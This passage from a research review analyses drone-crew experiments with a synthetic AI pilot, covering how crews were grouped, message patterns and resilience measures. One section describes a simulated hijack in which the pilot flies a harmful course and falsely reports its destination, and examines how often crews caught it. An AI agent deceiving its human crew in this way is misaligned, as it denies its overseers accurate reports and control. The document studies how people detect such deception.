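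The researchers have to choose the number of groups. McNeese and colleagues compared how much crews in the same group differed with two groups, three groups and so on. The differences shrank sharply with two groups, shrank a little more with three and then levelled off. The researchers chose three, although two would also have been defensible. The labels "low", "medium" and "high" therefore describe how these crews performed relative to each other, not to an outside standard of good performance.

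In Lematta's analysis of 19 crews, the seven low performers overcame an average of 1.1 failures per mission, the seven middle performers 1.4 and the five high performers 1.8. If those averages cover the nine missions with failures, crews in the three groups overcame an average of about 10, 13 and 16 of the 19 possible failures, a count that includes the hijack.

Part of this gap is built in, because the crews were grouped partly by how many failures they overcame. The size of that part depends on whether the measures were first put on a common scale, which McNeese and colleagues do not report. K-means groups crews by how close they are across mission score, target score and number of failures overcome. The two scores run to hundreds of points, while a crew can overcome at most 19 failures. Without a common scale, a difference of five failures counted no more than a difference of five points,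 so the two scores almost entirely determined the groups. Lematta's results are compatible with this. The grouping accounts for 77% of the variation in mission scores and 66% of the variation in target scores, but only 50% of the variation in failures overcome. Even if the number of failures overcome had no direct influence on the grouping, the measures would still overlap, because a crew that overcomes a failure also gets a good photograph.

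The groups' membership also changed between papers. Harrison and colleagues say they used the groups from McNeese and colleagues, but their eight high, seven medium and seven low performers add up to all 22 crews, including two high-scoring crews that McNeese and colleagues had left out. Those two fit most naturally among the high performers, and the group sizes suggest that Harrison and colleagues put them there. If so, the "high-performing" group in the 2024 paper includes two crews that overcame few failures, although the paper investigates failures.

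### New messages

Lematta used the groups to ask whether better crews explored more. Routine messages cannot fix most failures, so a crew has to try something new, such as sending the pilot an altitude reading or copying a message to a third person. Lematta therefore counted every message whose content, sender or recipient was new to the crew, but excluded routine coordination at targets because each new waypoint name would have made a message count as new.

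High performers sent an average of 46 new messages per mission, low performers 36 and middle performers 22. Lematta had predicted that high performers would send more than both other groups. They sent more than the middle performers, but the difference between high and low performers was not statistically significant.

The evidence for any difference between the groups is modest. Because the sample was small and the measure was new, Lematta used a significance level of 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05, which doubles the chance of finding a difference when none exists. The overall comparison of the three groups had a p-value of 0.053, which would have narrowly missed the usual threshold.

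If the pattern is real, sending more new messages does not by itself make a crew perform better. Lematta suggests that the low performers may have explored at the wrong moment or sent things that nobody needed, such as details about ordinary waypoints, while the high performers may have waited until they had their photograph. The middle performers may have concentrated on the routine and become less adaptable as a result. The number of new messages cannot confirm these ideas, because a clever solution and a confused question both count as new, and a crew that has lost control of the situation will also send many new messages.

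Lematta also expected crews to send more new messages when they met failures for the first time, and the averages seem consistent with this. Crews sent about 38 new messages per mission in Missions 2 to 4, when every failure was new, and about 29 in Missions 5 to 9, when the failures were repeated. The number rose to 45 in Mission 10, which included the hijack.

But the average in Mission 1 was 43, although nothing failed. A message can be new to a crew only once, so the number of new messages should fall as the crew uses more of them. Lematta acknowledges that learning could explain the decline and points to Mission 10 as the exception. But that mission was also the busiest, so the hijack, the extra work or both may have caused the increase.

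### Offering and requesting information

Harrison and colleagues classified messages by function, distinguishing "pushing" (offering information before anyone asks) from "pulling" (requesting it). Pushing includes status updates, suggestions and plans, while pulling includes questions about a crewmate's status and repeated requests. Two experimenters coded the messages independently and agreed closely.

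Earlier research on all-human teams had found that good teams push more and pull less when they are busy, because they anticipate what others need and save the time spent on questions. Harrison and colleagues expected high-performing drone crews to do the same as the failures became more complex. To allow for the different lengths of the failures, they divided the number of messages by the minutes that a crew spent on each one:

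| Messages per minute | Low performers | Medium performers | High performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, no failure | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| Pushing, automation failure | 1.42 | 1.43 | 1.59 |
| Pushing, autonomy failure | 1.50 | 1.57 | 2.04 |
| Pulling, no failure | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Pulling, automation failure | 1.35 | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| Pulling, autonomy failure | 1.39 | 1.26 | 1.63 |

All three groups communicated at a higher rate during failures. The medium and high performers had higher rates during the pilot's errors than during display failures, while the low performers communicated at about the same rate during both. Harrison and colleagues conclude that the better crews adjusted their communication to the complexity of the problem, and that the high performers did so most.

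Crews mostly did not switch from pulling information (asking for it) to pushing it (sending it unasked), although this was expected. High performers did more of both, and asked significantly more questions than medium performers when the pilot made errors. Harrison and colleagues take this to mean that requests for information are especially important when a crew with an autonomous member has problems. This is plausible, since a student who does not know what the pilot has understood may have to ask.

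However, the way the researchers counted messages weakens that conclusion, because they coded the simulated pilot's messages as well as the students'. In a full misunderstanding, the experimenter playing the pilot repeats a question on purpose, and when the pilot's display fails, the pilot has to ask for the missing figures. Both would count as pulling, so some of the increase probably comes from the script. The published averages do not separate the pilot's messages from the students'.

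Dividing by time can also inflate the rates of faster crews. Suppose that two crews each need four status updates to fix a failure. The crew that takes two minutes has a pushing rate of 2 per minute, and the crew that takes four minutes has a rate of 1. High performers could therefore have higher rates just because they solved the problems faster, even if they sent the same messages. Harrison and colleagues found no difference between the groups in total number of messages. This result rules out the explanation that high performers were simply more talkative, but it does not rule out an effect of speed, because it concerns message totals rather than rates.

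Pushing increased over the nine missions with failures, apart from a dip after the break between sessions. Harrison and colleagues interpret this as learning, but the type of error may also explain much of the increase. The clearest increases were from Mission 2 to 4, from Mission 7 to 8 and from Mission 9 to 10. Missions 4, 8 and 10 each had a partial misunderstanding, the error during which crews pushed most. During routine flying, where learning should have been easiest to see, the rate stayed fairly stable.

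Harrison and colleagues did find less pulling and more pushing in Missions 4 and 8. They attribute this to the combination of the most severe display failure and the most severe pilot error, which they say forced crews to communicate more efficiently. But Lematta's timetable lists the display failure in both missions as the loss of airspeed and altitude, which Harrison and colleagues describe as the milder failure of the pilot's screen, so the labels may be mixed up in one of the two papers. The timetable also lists the same pair of failures in Mission 10, where crews pulled significantly more than in Mission 8. The extra targets and the hijack may have changed how crews communicated in that last mission, but the pair of failures alone did not reliably make them pull less.

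## The simulated hijack of the pilot

McNeese and colleagues describe the hijack at the end of the last mission as a malicious cyberattack on the synthetic pilot. In the scenario, an attacker took over the pilot but did not tamper with the navigator's map, so the crew still had accurate information about where the aircraft was heading.

### A harmful course and a false report

In the simulated hijack, the pilot flew a course that endangered the aircraft and gave a false report of that course. In an autonomy failure, the pilot may also fly the wrong way, but it does not hide what it is doing.

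Demir and colleagues blur this distinction slightly by writing that the pilot could also give its crewmates misinformation during an autonomy failure. In that case, the false statements come from the same misunderstanding as the pilot's flying. If the pilot attaches an altitude limit to the wrong target, the mistake will appear in both its flying and its messages, whereas the hijacked pilot's messages did not match its actions.

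McNeese and colleagues name three grounds for trusting a teammate: ability, integrity (keeping to acceptable rules) and benevolence (sharing the team's aims). A pilot that leaves a target too early lacks ability, so it makes sense to correct it and ask whether it has understood. A hijacked pilot may fly well, but the crew can no longer rely on its aims or its reports, and its answer to the same question may be false.

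The two cases can look alike at first. In both, the aircraft turns away although nobody has asked it to.

| | Early departure | Hijack |
|---|---|---|
| Where the aircraft heads | The next target | The forbidden waypoint |
| What the pilot reports | Nothing false about its course | A false destination |
| What the crew should do | Order the pilot back | Write to intelligence |
| Earlier cases in the experiment | Four | None |

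The pilot had left a target early as recently as Mission 9, so a student who saw the aircraft turn away in Mission 10 had good reason to think that the pilot was doing the same thing again and that the cause was harmless.

The best way to tell a hijacked pilot from one that had left early was to check the heading on the map. Either pilot could name a legitimate target when asked where it was going, so the answer was useful only to a student who compared it with the map.

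The students could also have tested the pilot by ordering it back. A pilot that had left early would return, but it is less clear how the hijacked pilot reacted. Demir and colleagues write that crews recovered from the attack, as from autonomy failures, by sending the pilot persistent messages. That conflicts with McNeese and colleagues and Lematta, who both describe the remedy as a message to intelligence. If persistent messages could bring the hijacked pilot back, a crew could have solved the problem without realising it was an attack.

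### From the warning to the denial

During training, the experimenters pointed out the forbidden waypoint to the navigator and said that the crew should alert intelligence if the aircraft moved towards it. The navigator therefore knew in advance how to recognise the danger and how to respond.

But the training took place at the start of the first session, and the hijack came near the end of the second, one or two weeks later. By then the crew had flown for more than six hours and dealt with 18 other failures. McNeese and colleagues do not mention a reminder. A navigator who failed to report the hijack may have forgotten the instruction, even if the map had made the danger obvious.

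The instruction sheets beside the students' screens did not help them report the hijack to intelligence. Every sample message in Lematta's copies is addressed to the pilot. The sheets also told students to avoid sending unnecessary information to other team members. The students had to remember that intelligence existed and write the report themselves.

Sources disagree about when the attack began. McNeese and colleagues put it in the last 10 minutes of the mission, as do Cooke and *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience* (Grimm, Gorman and colleagues, 2023). Lematta puts it in the last 20. Crews had 40 minutes to photograph 20 targets, or two minutes each on average, so the 10-minute difference amounts to about five targets. An earlier start could also have given the students twice as long to notice the problem.

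No source gives a separate time limit for the hijack. Grimm and colleagues report that each of the pilot's ordinary errors lasted 420 seconds, and Demir and colleagues mention a limit of about 400 seconds for failures in general, which may include the attack. It is also unclear how long the aircraft took to reach enemy territory. A crew could have had several minutes to compare the pilot's messages with the map, or much less if the forbidden waypoint was close.

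An invented example shows what a successful response required. The aircraft is supposed to fly to F-area, but the navigator sees it turning towards the forbidden waypoint. The navigator writes to the pilot, "Are we going to F-area?" The pilot replies, "The next waypoint is F-area." A normal pilot would write the same thing, and it appears to answer the question. The navigator looks at the map again, sees that the aircraft has not changed course and writes to intelligence, "The aircraft is flying to the enemy waypoint."

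In this example, the pilot gives the false report because the navigator asks. McNeese and colleagues likewise describe the pilot as denying its destination, which suggests a reply to a question or an accusation. Cooke's slides describe it as giving "appropriate feedback" while entering the wrong area, which could also mean that it kept sending its usual messages. If the pilot gave a false destination only when asked, then for a crew that never asked, the hijack would have involved only an aircraft on the wrong course and no denial.

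Reporting the hijack to intelligence counted as success but also ended the mission, so a crew that did so lost its remaining time to photograph targets. If the students knew that a report would end the mission, some may have hesitated to make one, particularly since they saw their scores after every mission. McNeese and colleagues do not say whether the students knew this, or how a mission that ended early was scored.

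### How many crews stopped the hijack

McNeese and colleagues report that 41% of the 22 crews overcame the attack, which means nine crews. Cooke's slides give the same percentage for 22 crews, although another slide puts the number of crews at 21. The percentage must refer to 22 crews, because nine successes out of 21 would be 43%, and neither eight nor nine out of 20 would round to 41%.

The result is imprecise because each crew faced the hijack only once. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion from a small sample, has this formula:

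(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p = 9/22 is the observed proportion, n = 22 is the number of crews, and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 42% plus or minus 19 percentage points, or 23% to 61%. This is too wide to show whether most similar crews would miss such an attack or a modest majority would catch it.

Crews still stopped the hijack less often than they overcame the other failures, where their success rate was about 65%. If each crew had a 65% chance of stopping the hijack, nine or fewer of the 22 crews would succeed only about 2% of the time. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the calculation cannot show whether the deception caused it.

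Few later analyses cover the hijack. Demir and colleagues left it out of their study of trust, and Grimm and colleagues left it out of their statistical tests on this experiment, both because it happened only once. That was sensible, since 22 yes-or-no results cannot support much analysis. As a result, the published evidence on the hijack is mostly the success rate and a comparison of two crews.

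### One crew that caught the attack and one that missed it

In *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke compare a strong crew and a weak crew on Mission 10. The strong crew stopped the hijack, while the weak crew missed it and communicated less during it.

Demir, McNeese and Cooke suggest that the weak crew's photographer either failed to anticipate what the others needed or did not know about the attack. The second explanation seems quite likely, because the experimenters had pointed out the forbidden waypoint to the navigator, who also had the map. The photographer's status screen normally showed the next waypoint and how far the aircraft had strayed from its course, so an attentive photographer might have noticed something odd. But without a message from the navigator, the photographer would have had trouble recognising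 it as a flight into enemy territory.

The navigator's behaviour during the hijack would be more informative, but Demir, McNeese and Cooke do not describe it. If the navigator saw the wrong course and kept quiet, the crew failed to share information it already had. If the navigator was busy planning the next part of the route and did not look, nobody had the information to share.

The communication data are not detailed enough to settle this, because the researchers recorded only whether each crew member sent at least one message in each minute. A question about the aircraft's heading counted the same as a routine message giving the altitude limit for the next target. The data also included the pilot's messages, so some of the strong crew's extra communication may have come from the experimenter answering the students' questions.

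It is also uncertain whether the strong crew succeeded because it wrote more, since noticing an attack may itself lead a student to write more. How the researchers chose the crews adds to this problem. Demir, McNeese and Cooke say they picked the pair by each crew's efficiency at the targets in Mission 10. An earlier conference paper, *The Complex Dynamics of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2018), compares what is probably the same pair, but says the researchers picked one crew that did well and one that did badly at overcoming failures and the attack.

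Two crews chosen for their opposite results are bound to differ in many ways, so comparing them shows what success and failure can look like but not whether communication predicts success. To test that, the researchers would have had to compare all nine successful crews with all 13 unsuccessful ones, preferably using messages sent before anyone reported the attack.

### Why fewer crews overcame it

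The result is consistent with the simplest explanation, that people have difficulty with a teammate that gives false information, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of the false report. No crew had a pilot that flew to the forbidden waypoint and reported it truthfully, or one that gave a false report about a harmless detour. If half of the crews had faced the same dangerous course without a denial, comparing the two halves would have shown how much the denial mattered.

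The hijack also differed from the other failures in ways that had nothing to do with deceit:

- Crews met it only once, whereas they met each of the other types at least twice. The rates for the other failures therefore include attempts by crews that already knew the remedy.
- It came at the end of the sixth mission of a long day, when the students were probably tired.
- It came in the busiest mission, with targets spread over seven restricted zones instead of five. The navigator had more waypoints to plan and less time to watch the map.
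- It required a message to someone whom the crew had not needed for any earlier failure.

A fairer comparison would use only the failures in Mission 10, where the same tired students also met a display failure and a misunderstanding by the pilot under the same workload. If they overcame most of those but only 41% of the hijacks, fatigue and workload would be poor explanations for the gap. Comparing the hijack with the first occurrence of each other failure type, in Missions 2 to 4, would allow for the lack of practice. McNeese and colleagues don't report the rates needed for either comparison.

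Cooke reports that photographers had a lower workload than navigators over the experiment. The navigator was therefore busier, but also had more of the information needed to recognise the attack, including the map and the warning. Either student could report the hijack, but detecting it depended heavily on the navigator. Showing the forbidden waypoint to both students, or giving the photographer a map, might have raised the success rate without making anyone better at recognising deceit.

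The earlier failures could have affected the result in either direction. By Mission 10, the students had seen the pilot make nine mistakes. They had also seen nine display failures, but in those the figures disappeared from the screen and were never wrong. The students therefore had reason to trust the map over the pilot when the two disagreed. On the other hand, they had learned to treat the pilot's odd behaviour as a mistake they could correct with another message, which could have led a crew to keep repeating the next waypoint to a hijacked pilot.

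The advance warning should have made the hijack easier to catch, because it told the students that an attack was possible, which place was dangerous and whom to tell. Operators without that warning might do worse. However, professional crews would also have more training, established reporting procedures and a stronger reason to care about losing the aircraft. The 41% is therefore a poor estimate of how often real crews would catch a hijack, and it could be too high or too low.

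### Noticing, disbelieving and reporting

A crew counted as successful only if someone noticed that the aircraft was off course, someone rejected the pilot's account, and someone wrote to intelligence.

Very different patterns could produce the same success rate. If about 74% of crews noticed the wrong course, 74% of those disbelieved the pilot and 74% of those reported the attack, about 41% would succeed, and crews would need help with all three steps. The rate would also be 41% if every crew noticed the wrong course and disbelieved the pilot, but only nine remembered to contact intelligence. In that case, adding a line about contacting intelligence to the instruction sheets might solve most of the problem.

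The chat messages could narrow down the step at which crews failed. The laboratory's coding guide, which Lematta reprints, gives the example of a navigator asking the pilot, "Are we headed to the next target? We appear to be off course." A crew that sent such a message during the hijack had noticed something wrong. If it dropped the subject after the pilot's denial, it had probably believed the pilot. A crew that kept objecting, or in which one student warned the other, had probably not believed the denial and had failed at the last step.

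A student's silence is harder to interpret, because the student may not have looked at the map, may have believed a routine report from the pilot, or may have decided to get one more photograph before the mission ended. Interviews after the mission could have helped to distinguish these cases. The questionnaires could not have established whether a student believed the report, since students rated their trust after Mission 4 and again after Mission 10, when the hijack was over. A low rating after Mission 10 could reflect distrust that helped the crew catch the attack or distrust that resulted from it.

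For each failure, the experimenters separately recorded the messages in which a crew shared what it had perceived, the messages in which it coordinated its response, and whether it succeeded. They called this measure Coordinated Awareness of Situation by Teams. It could show how many of the 13 crews that did not report the hijack had still discussed the wrong course. McNeese and colleagues publish only the overall success rate, which shows that nine crews reported the attack but not how many others noticed it.

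The results also omit false alarms. A crew that wrote to intelligence whenever the aircraft turned unexpectedly would have stopped the hijack, even if it could not tell an attack from an ordinary error. Such a crew would also abort many missions needlessly. To judge how well people recognise an attack, researchers need to know how often people report real attacks and how often they report harmless events.

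The pilot's early departures were suitable harmless events, and the schedule called for 88 of them across all the crews. If the nine successful crews never wrote to intelligence on those occasions, that would be good evidence that they could tell the difference, but if they often did, their success would owe more to caution than to recognition. The chat logs should show how often they wrote, but McNeese and colleagues do not report it.

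### Attacks on aircraft with human pilots

The Arizona crews dealt with an attack on an agent, and a student who had doubts about the agent could check the map. In other attacks, the instruments may be wrong. If an attacker falsified the aircraft's position, for example, the map could show the whole crew the wrong location even though the pilot was competent and truthful. Believing the map over the pilot, which helped in Arizona, would then be a mistake. The crew would need another source to compare with both, such as the camera's view of the ground.

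The Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a network of universities that does research for the US Department of Defense, planned an experiment in which people fly the drone themselves. It aimed to study how people and machines work together when a cyberattack degrades military systems, and to turn the findings into training guidelines (SERC, 2018). The pilots have to reconfigure the disrupted system and sustain the mission, whereas the Arizona students only had to recognise and report the attack.

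That makes success harder to define. Shutting down a system that an attacker might control may make the aircraft safer but remove a capability the mission needs. SERC therefore planned a model of how pilots balance time, cost, the quality of the result and their own confidence while the mission continues. The Arizona experimenters had settled this question in advance by ending the mission as soon as a student reported the hijack.

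SERC also proposed an "intelligent Sentinel" that takes into account how willing the pilot is to take risks. It might alert a pilot who tends to explain away warning signs, or reassure one who is too quick to abort. But when the Sentinel disagreed with the aircraft's instruments, the pilot would still have to decide which to believe, as the Arizona crews did, and an attacker might have compromised the Sentinel too.

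## How the crews' resilience was measured

The number of failures that a crew overcame does not measure how quickly it recovered. If the pilot's altitude display fails in two crews at the same target, one crew might get its photograph after 60 seconds and the other after 390. They would get the same credit, because both finished within the 420 seconds that Grimm and colleagues allow for this failure. The mission score does not distinguish them well either, because it covers the whole 40 minutes and the experimenters disturbed only two of the 11 to 13 targets in an ordinary mission.

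Resilience researchers want to measure what happens between a disruption and the recovery. Grimm and colleagues define resilience as a system's capacity to respond rapidly, adapt and recover when conditions exceed what it could previously handle. They distinguish it from robustness, which means getting through a new disturbance without losing performance. When a screen goes blank, a robust crew hardly slows down, while one that is only resilient slows down and then catches up.

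This definition covers only conditions that the crew could not already handle. The first time a pilot lost its altitude reading, the crew had to invent a response. By Mission 10 the same failure had occurred several times, and a quick recovery may have shown only that the students remembered the solution. The resilience studies still pool early and late failures.

### Time to design a response and time to carry it out

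The first measure came from outside the drone laboratory. In *Measuring Resilience*, Hoffman and Hancock (2017) proposed comparing resilience across different systems and kinds of work by timing the steps of a recovery. These steps include recognising that something is wrong, working out what it is, and setting and reaching new goals. Their proposal was conceptual, and they left its validation to later research.

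*An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* applies the idea to the 22 crews of the main experiment. It measures how long each crew took to design a new process and how long it took to carry that process out. The researchers calculated both times from when crew members sent messages, and expressed each as a share of the 2,400 seconds in a mission.

In an invented example, the pilot loses its airspeed and altitude readings and asks the photographer for them. In a fast crew, the photographer realises within 24 seconds that the pilot will need regular readings. The crew takes another 36 seconds to pass on the figures, adjust the altitude and take the picture. In a slow crew, the photographer answers once, waits, and asks the navigator what is wrong. The students settle on regular reports only after four minutes.

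| | Fast crew | Slow crew |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the response | 24 s (1%) | 240 s (10%) |
| Carrying it out | 36 s (1.5%) | 150 s (6.25%) |
| Total | 60 s (2.5%) | 390 s (16.25%) |

The slow crew lost most of its time working out what to do, so it would probably benefit more from learning to recognise the failure than from practising typing readings. A single recovery time would not show this. Dividing by 2,400 doesn't affect the comparison, because all the missions were the same length.

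The measure depends on messages, which show a crew's thinking only indirectly. One student may work out the whole solution before sending a single message, while another thinks aloud in the chat from the start. The published summary gives no rule for deciding which message ends the design phase, and no account of how the researchers treated the failures that crews never overcame, about a third of the total. If they left those out, a failure that only the quick crews overcame would seem easy to recover from, because the slower crews would have no completion time.

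### Why pilot errors may have taken longer

The researchers found that crews were more resilient during display failures than during the pilot's errors. They published no average times or statistical tests, so the size of the difference is unknown. Crews overcame nearly equal shares of the two kinds of failure, which is compatible with a difference in resilience because they could have taken longer to overcome one kind.

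The researchers' first explanation is that display failures were more explicit, since at least one crew member contacted the others about them. But when the pilot's display failed, that crew member was presumably the pilot, played by an experimenter following a script, so the experimenter took the first step in the crew's response. The result may therefore be weaker evidence about the students than it seems.

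Their second explanation, that students needed more time to recognise the pilot's errors, describes much the same difference from the students' side, but it can be tested. If students were slow to recognise errors, most of the extra time should have been in the design phase, and crews should have taken longer to deal with a wrong altitude than with a repeated question, which anyone could read in the chat. The summary reports neither comparison.

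The third explanation is that students trusted the pilot too much, lacked confidence in themselves and let the error continue. If many students had let errors continue to the end, crews should have overcome clearly fewer pilot errors than display failures, but they did not. Too much trust could still have made students wait before they objected. The questionnaires provide little evidence of this, because students' trust in the pilot fell between the two sessions. However, two ratings in ten missions are too few to show whether a student hesitated at a particular target.

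The repairs themselves may also have taken longer, for reasons unrelated to recognition or trust. A pilot that misunderstood a message could keep misunderstanding it until the students repeated themselves, so even a crew that recognised the problem at once might need several attempts. A pilot that had left early had to fly back.

The failures also differed in length. According to Grimm and colleagues, the photographer's display failures lasted 300 seconds, while the pilot's display failures and errors each lasted 420. The timetables disagree on whether two or three of the nine display failures were the photographer's. If the researchers counted time only while a failure lasted, recovery times could reach 420 seconds for the longer failures but only 300 for the shorter ones.

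### Signals from the aircraft, the controls and the chat

Messages are only one part of a crew's response. The photographer may change the camera settings, the navigator may replan the route, and the aircraft may climb or turn. David Grimm, Jamie Gorman and their colleagues therefore tried to measure how the whole system changed during a failure.

The researchers first published their work in conference papers. In 2018, Grimm, Demir and colleagues compared all-human crews with crews that flew with the working software pilot in *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*. The same year, *The Complex Dynamics of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* applied similar methods to one strong and one weak crew from the main experiment. The fullest account is the 2023 paper by Grimm and colleagues, which covers both the main experiment and the later training experiment.

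The researchers use a method they call layered dynamics, which draws on 39 signals in three layers. They analyse each layer separately, then all three together as the "system" layer.

| Layer | Signals | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 9 | Changes in speed, altitude, heading, fuel and so on |
| Controls | 21 | The pilot's flight controls, the photographer's camera controls, the navigator's route planning |
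| Communication | 9 | Who sends a chat message to whom |

The researchers convert every signal into a symbol once a second. Speed, for example, can be rising, falling, constant or in an alarm state. The chat signals record when someone sends or reads a message, but not its content. A layer's state is the combination of all its symbols at one moment. If the photographer changes a camera setting while everything else stays the same, the controls layer enters a new state, and so does the whole system.

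Even if each signal could only be on or off, there would be hundreds of billions of possible states, and a crew would visit very few of them. The researchers measured only how many different states a crew passed through and how evenly it divided its time among them. They did not try to identify good or bad states.

### Reorganisation and recovery time

The measure of variety is Shannon entropy, calculated over a window of 120 seconds that moves forward one second at a time:

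H = −Σ pₙ log₂ pₙ

Here pₙ is the share of the window that the system spends in state n. The entropy is 0 if the system stays in one state for all 120 seconds, 1 if it divides the time equally between two states, and 2 if it divides the time equally among four. If it spends 90 seconds in one state and 30 in another, the entropy is about 0.81, because the system is more predictable than with an even split between two states.

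Grimm and colleagues call a rise in entropy "reorganisation", which suggests that the crew is finding a new way to work, but the rise shows only that more is changing. A crew that calmly sets up a relay of altitude readings could have the same entropy as one that presses buttons in confusion.

They also measured how unusual each change was. To do this, they found other moments in the entropy record with a similar value, averaged what happened in the 20 seconds after each, and used that average as a prediction. The novelty of the reorganisation is the gap between this prediction and what the crew did. The researchers acknowledge that a drop in variety can be just as novel as a rise.

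To time a recovery, they used the concept of relaxation time, meaning how long a disturbed system takes to settle. They counted three times in seconds from the start of the failure:

- "Initial" is when reorganisation first goes beyond a 99% confidence interval, and represents the start of the response.
- "Peak" is when reorganisation reaches its most extreme value, and represents adaptation.
- "End" is the last moment at which reorganisation is still outside the interval, and represents recovery.

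Suppose a failure lasts 420 seconds. One crew's entropy first leaves the interval after 40 seconds, peaks after 90 and returns for good after 150. Another crew's entropy first leaves the interval after 200 seconds, peaks after 290 and returns for good after 380. Grimm and colleagues would expect the first crew to have performed better, because it started to respond and settled sooner.

The researchers calculated the interval from the entropy values during the same failure, to ensure that every failure yielded all three times. Even a crew that never noticed the failure would therefore receive a start, a peak and an end, because its entropy would still be higher at some moments in those 420 seconds than at others. Comparing each failure with the crew's own routine flying would have allowed for crews that did not respond at all.

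The End time also marks a crew's return to ordinary variety, but the crew may not be working well again. A crew that gives up and flies on quietly also reaches an End time.

### Comparing the failure target with the next one

To check these times against performance, Grimm and colleagues created a "ground truth resilience score". The score is a crew's target processing efficiency at the target after the failure, minus its efficiency at the target where the failure occurred. Efficiency falls with each second spent at a target and with a bad or missing photo.

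In one example from pilot errors, a crew scored 938 at the failure target and 974 at the next, a difference of 36. In another, a crew scored 622 and then 935, a difference of 313. The second crew gets a much higher "resilience" score, although the first did better at both targets, because the failure hurt the second crew more and left it more to recover. A crew that does badly at both targets gets a resilience score near zero, as does a crew that does well at both.

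Because of this ambiguity, the researchers also sorted crews by their most common pattern across the failures. They counted 29 as doing well at both targets, nine as doing badly and then recovering, and 19 as doing badly at both. None typically did well at the failure target and badly afterwards. These counts total 57, but the two experiments had only 52 crews, so some crews may have had two equally common patterns and been counted twice.

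The most common pattern was thus robustness, with little visible harm to recover from. But a crew can score well on target processing efficiency by leaving a difficult target without a photograph, so the robust group may include some crews that gave up quickly. The classification would be more convincing if it also accounted for whether the crew had overcome the failure.

The researchers support their distinction between robust and recovering crews by citing a strong negative correlation between the score at the failure target and the change afterwards, which was −0.63 for pilot errors in the main experiment. Much of this correlation arises because the change is calculated by subtracting the score at the failure target from the later score. If the two scores were unrelated and equally spread, the first would still have a correlation of −1/√2, or about −0.71, with the change. The correlations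 in the training experiment, −0.67 for one kind of failure and −0.76 for another, are also close to this figure, so these correlations provide very little evidence about resilience.

### What the two experiments found

Grimm and colleagues expected crews to reorganise more during failures than during routine flight. They based this on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds that a controller needs at least as many different responses as the situation demands. In the main experiment, entropy was higher during display failures than during routine flight, and higher still during the pilot's errors.

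Entropy was higher during pilot errors, which seems to fit the idea that these were harder, but the data also included the pilot's own behaviour. A pilot that flies off early changes the aircraft's heading, and one that keeps repeating a question adds messages to the chat, so entropy can rise before either student reacts. Grimm and colleagues suggest that future studies filter out individual crew members. Removing the pilot's actions would show how much the students had reorganised.

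In the 2023 comparison, low, medium and high performers showed similar increases in entropy during failures. Earlier, in *Layered Dynamics and System Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams Under Degraded Conditions*, Grimm, Demir and colleagues (2019) had associated higher entropy in the vehicle and communication layers with better adaptation to both kinds of failure. They thought weak crews anticipated targets poorly and were late to use their equipment. The 2023 comparison gives no sign that better crews change more, so the timing of the changes is the more promising explanation for their better performance.

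The training experiment provided a second test, with 30 crews and some new failures. In the "hybrid" failure, the pilot lost its airspeed and altitude and also left the target early. In another, the crew's screens shut down one after another. In a third, the photographer's messages no longer reached the pilot, so the navigator had to relay them. The experiment also repeated the hijack. Entropy again rose during failures, but these supposedly more complex failures did not raise it more than the pilot's ordinary errors did.

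The central prediction was that crews with shorter relaxation times would perform better, which would appear as a negative correlation. To avoid giving weight to chance findings, the researchers concentrated on correlations stronger than 0.3. These are the main ones between relaxation times and performance:

| Experiment and failure | Layer and measure | Measure of success | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
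| Main: pilot error | Vehicle, entropy | Target efficiency | −0.32 to −0.33 |
| Training: hybrid | Communication, novelty | Target efficiency | −0.52 |
| Training: hybrid | Communication, entropy | Failure overcome | −0.37 to −0.43 |
| Training: shutdown | System, entropy | Target efficiency | −0.39 to −0.40 |
| Training: hijack | Vehicle, entropy | Mission score | −0.44 to −0.53 |
| Training: hijack | System, novelty | Failure overcome | −0.46 to −0.47 |
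| Training: pilot error | Vehicle, novelty | Mission score | +0.29 to +0.33 |

Most of these are in the predicted direction, and Grimm and colleagues conclude that faster reorganisation is associated with better performance. Grimm had reported the same pattern in his 2020 thesis, *Dynamical Analysis and Modeling of Team Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, but he appears to have used the same two experiments, so the thesis is not independent support.

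The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. In the main experiment, the researchers calculated 192 correlations, of which about ten would be significant by chance. Of the 192, 32 were significant, but many were tiny and some were in the opposite direction. For example, during display failures, crews that reorganised later were slightly more likely to overcome the failure. In the training experiment, most of the new failures happened once per crew. With 30 crews, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be significant, so any significant result also passed the 0.3 threshold.

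In the main experiment's clearest result, crews whose aircraft changed its behaviour sooner during a pilot error were more efficient at the target. This result also failed to reappear in the training experiment. That experiment included pilot errors too, but no such correlation was significant, and the strongest one for these errors linked slower change to a better mission score. Grimm and colleagues think that crews may reorganise in different layers depending on the failure, but admit that they cannot predict which layer will matter. They may be right, but chance findings would also be expected to move from layer to layer.

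Even the original correlation may be partly an artifact of the measures. A crew that gets its photograph quickly scores well for efficiency and also leaves early, which changes the aircraft's speed and heading. Early change in the vehicle layer could therefore result from finishing early, rather than being a sign of the adaptation that made it possible.

Splitting relaxation time into three phases seems to have added little, because the correlations for Initial, Peak and End are often nearly identical. For the hybrid failure, all three round to −0.52. Perhaps the entropy was extreme only briefly, so the three moments were close together. Hoffman and Hancock's distinction between designing a response and carrying it out is still useful, but these measures do not clearly separate the two.

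### Repeated patterns in the chat

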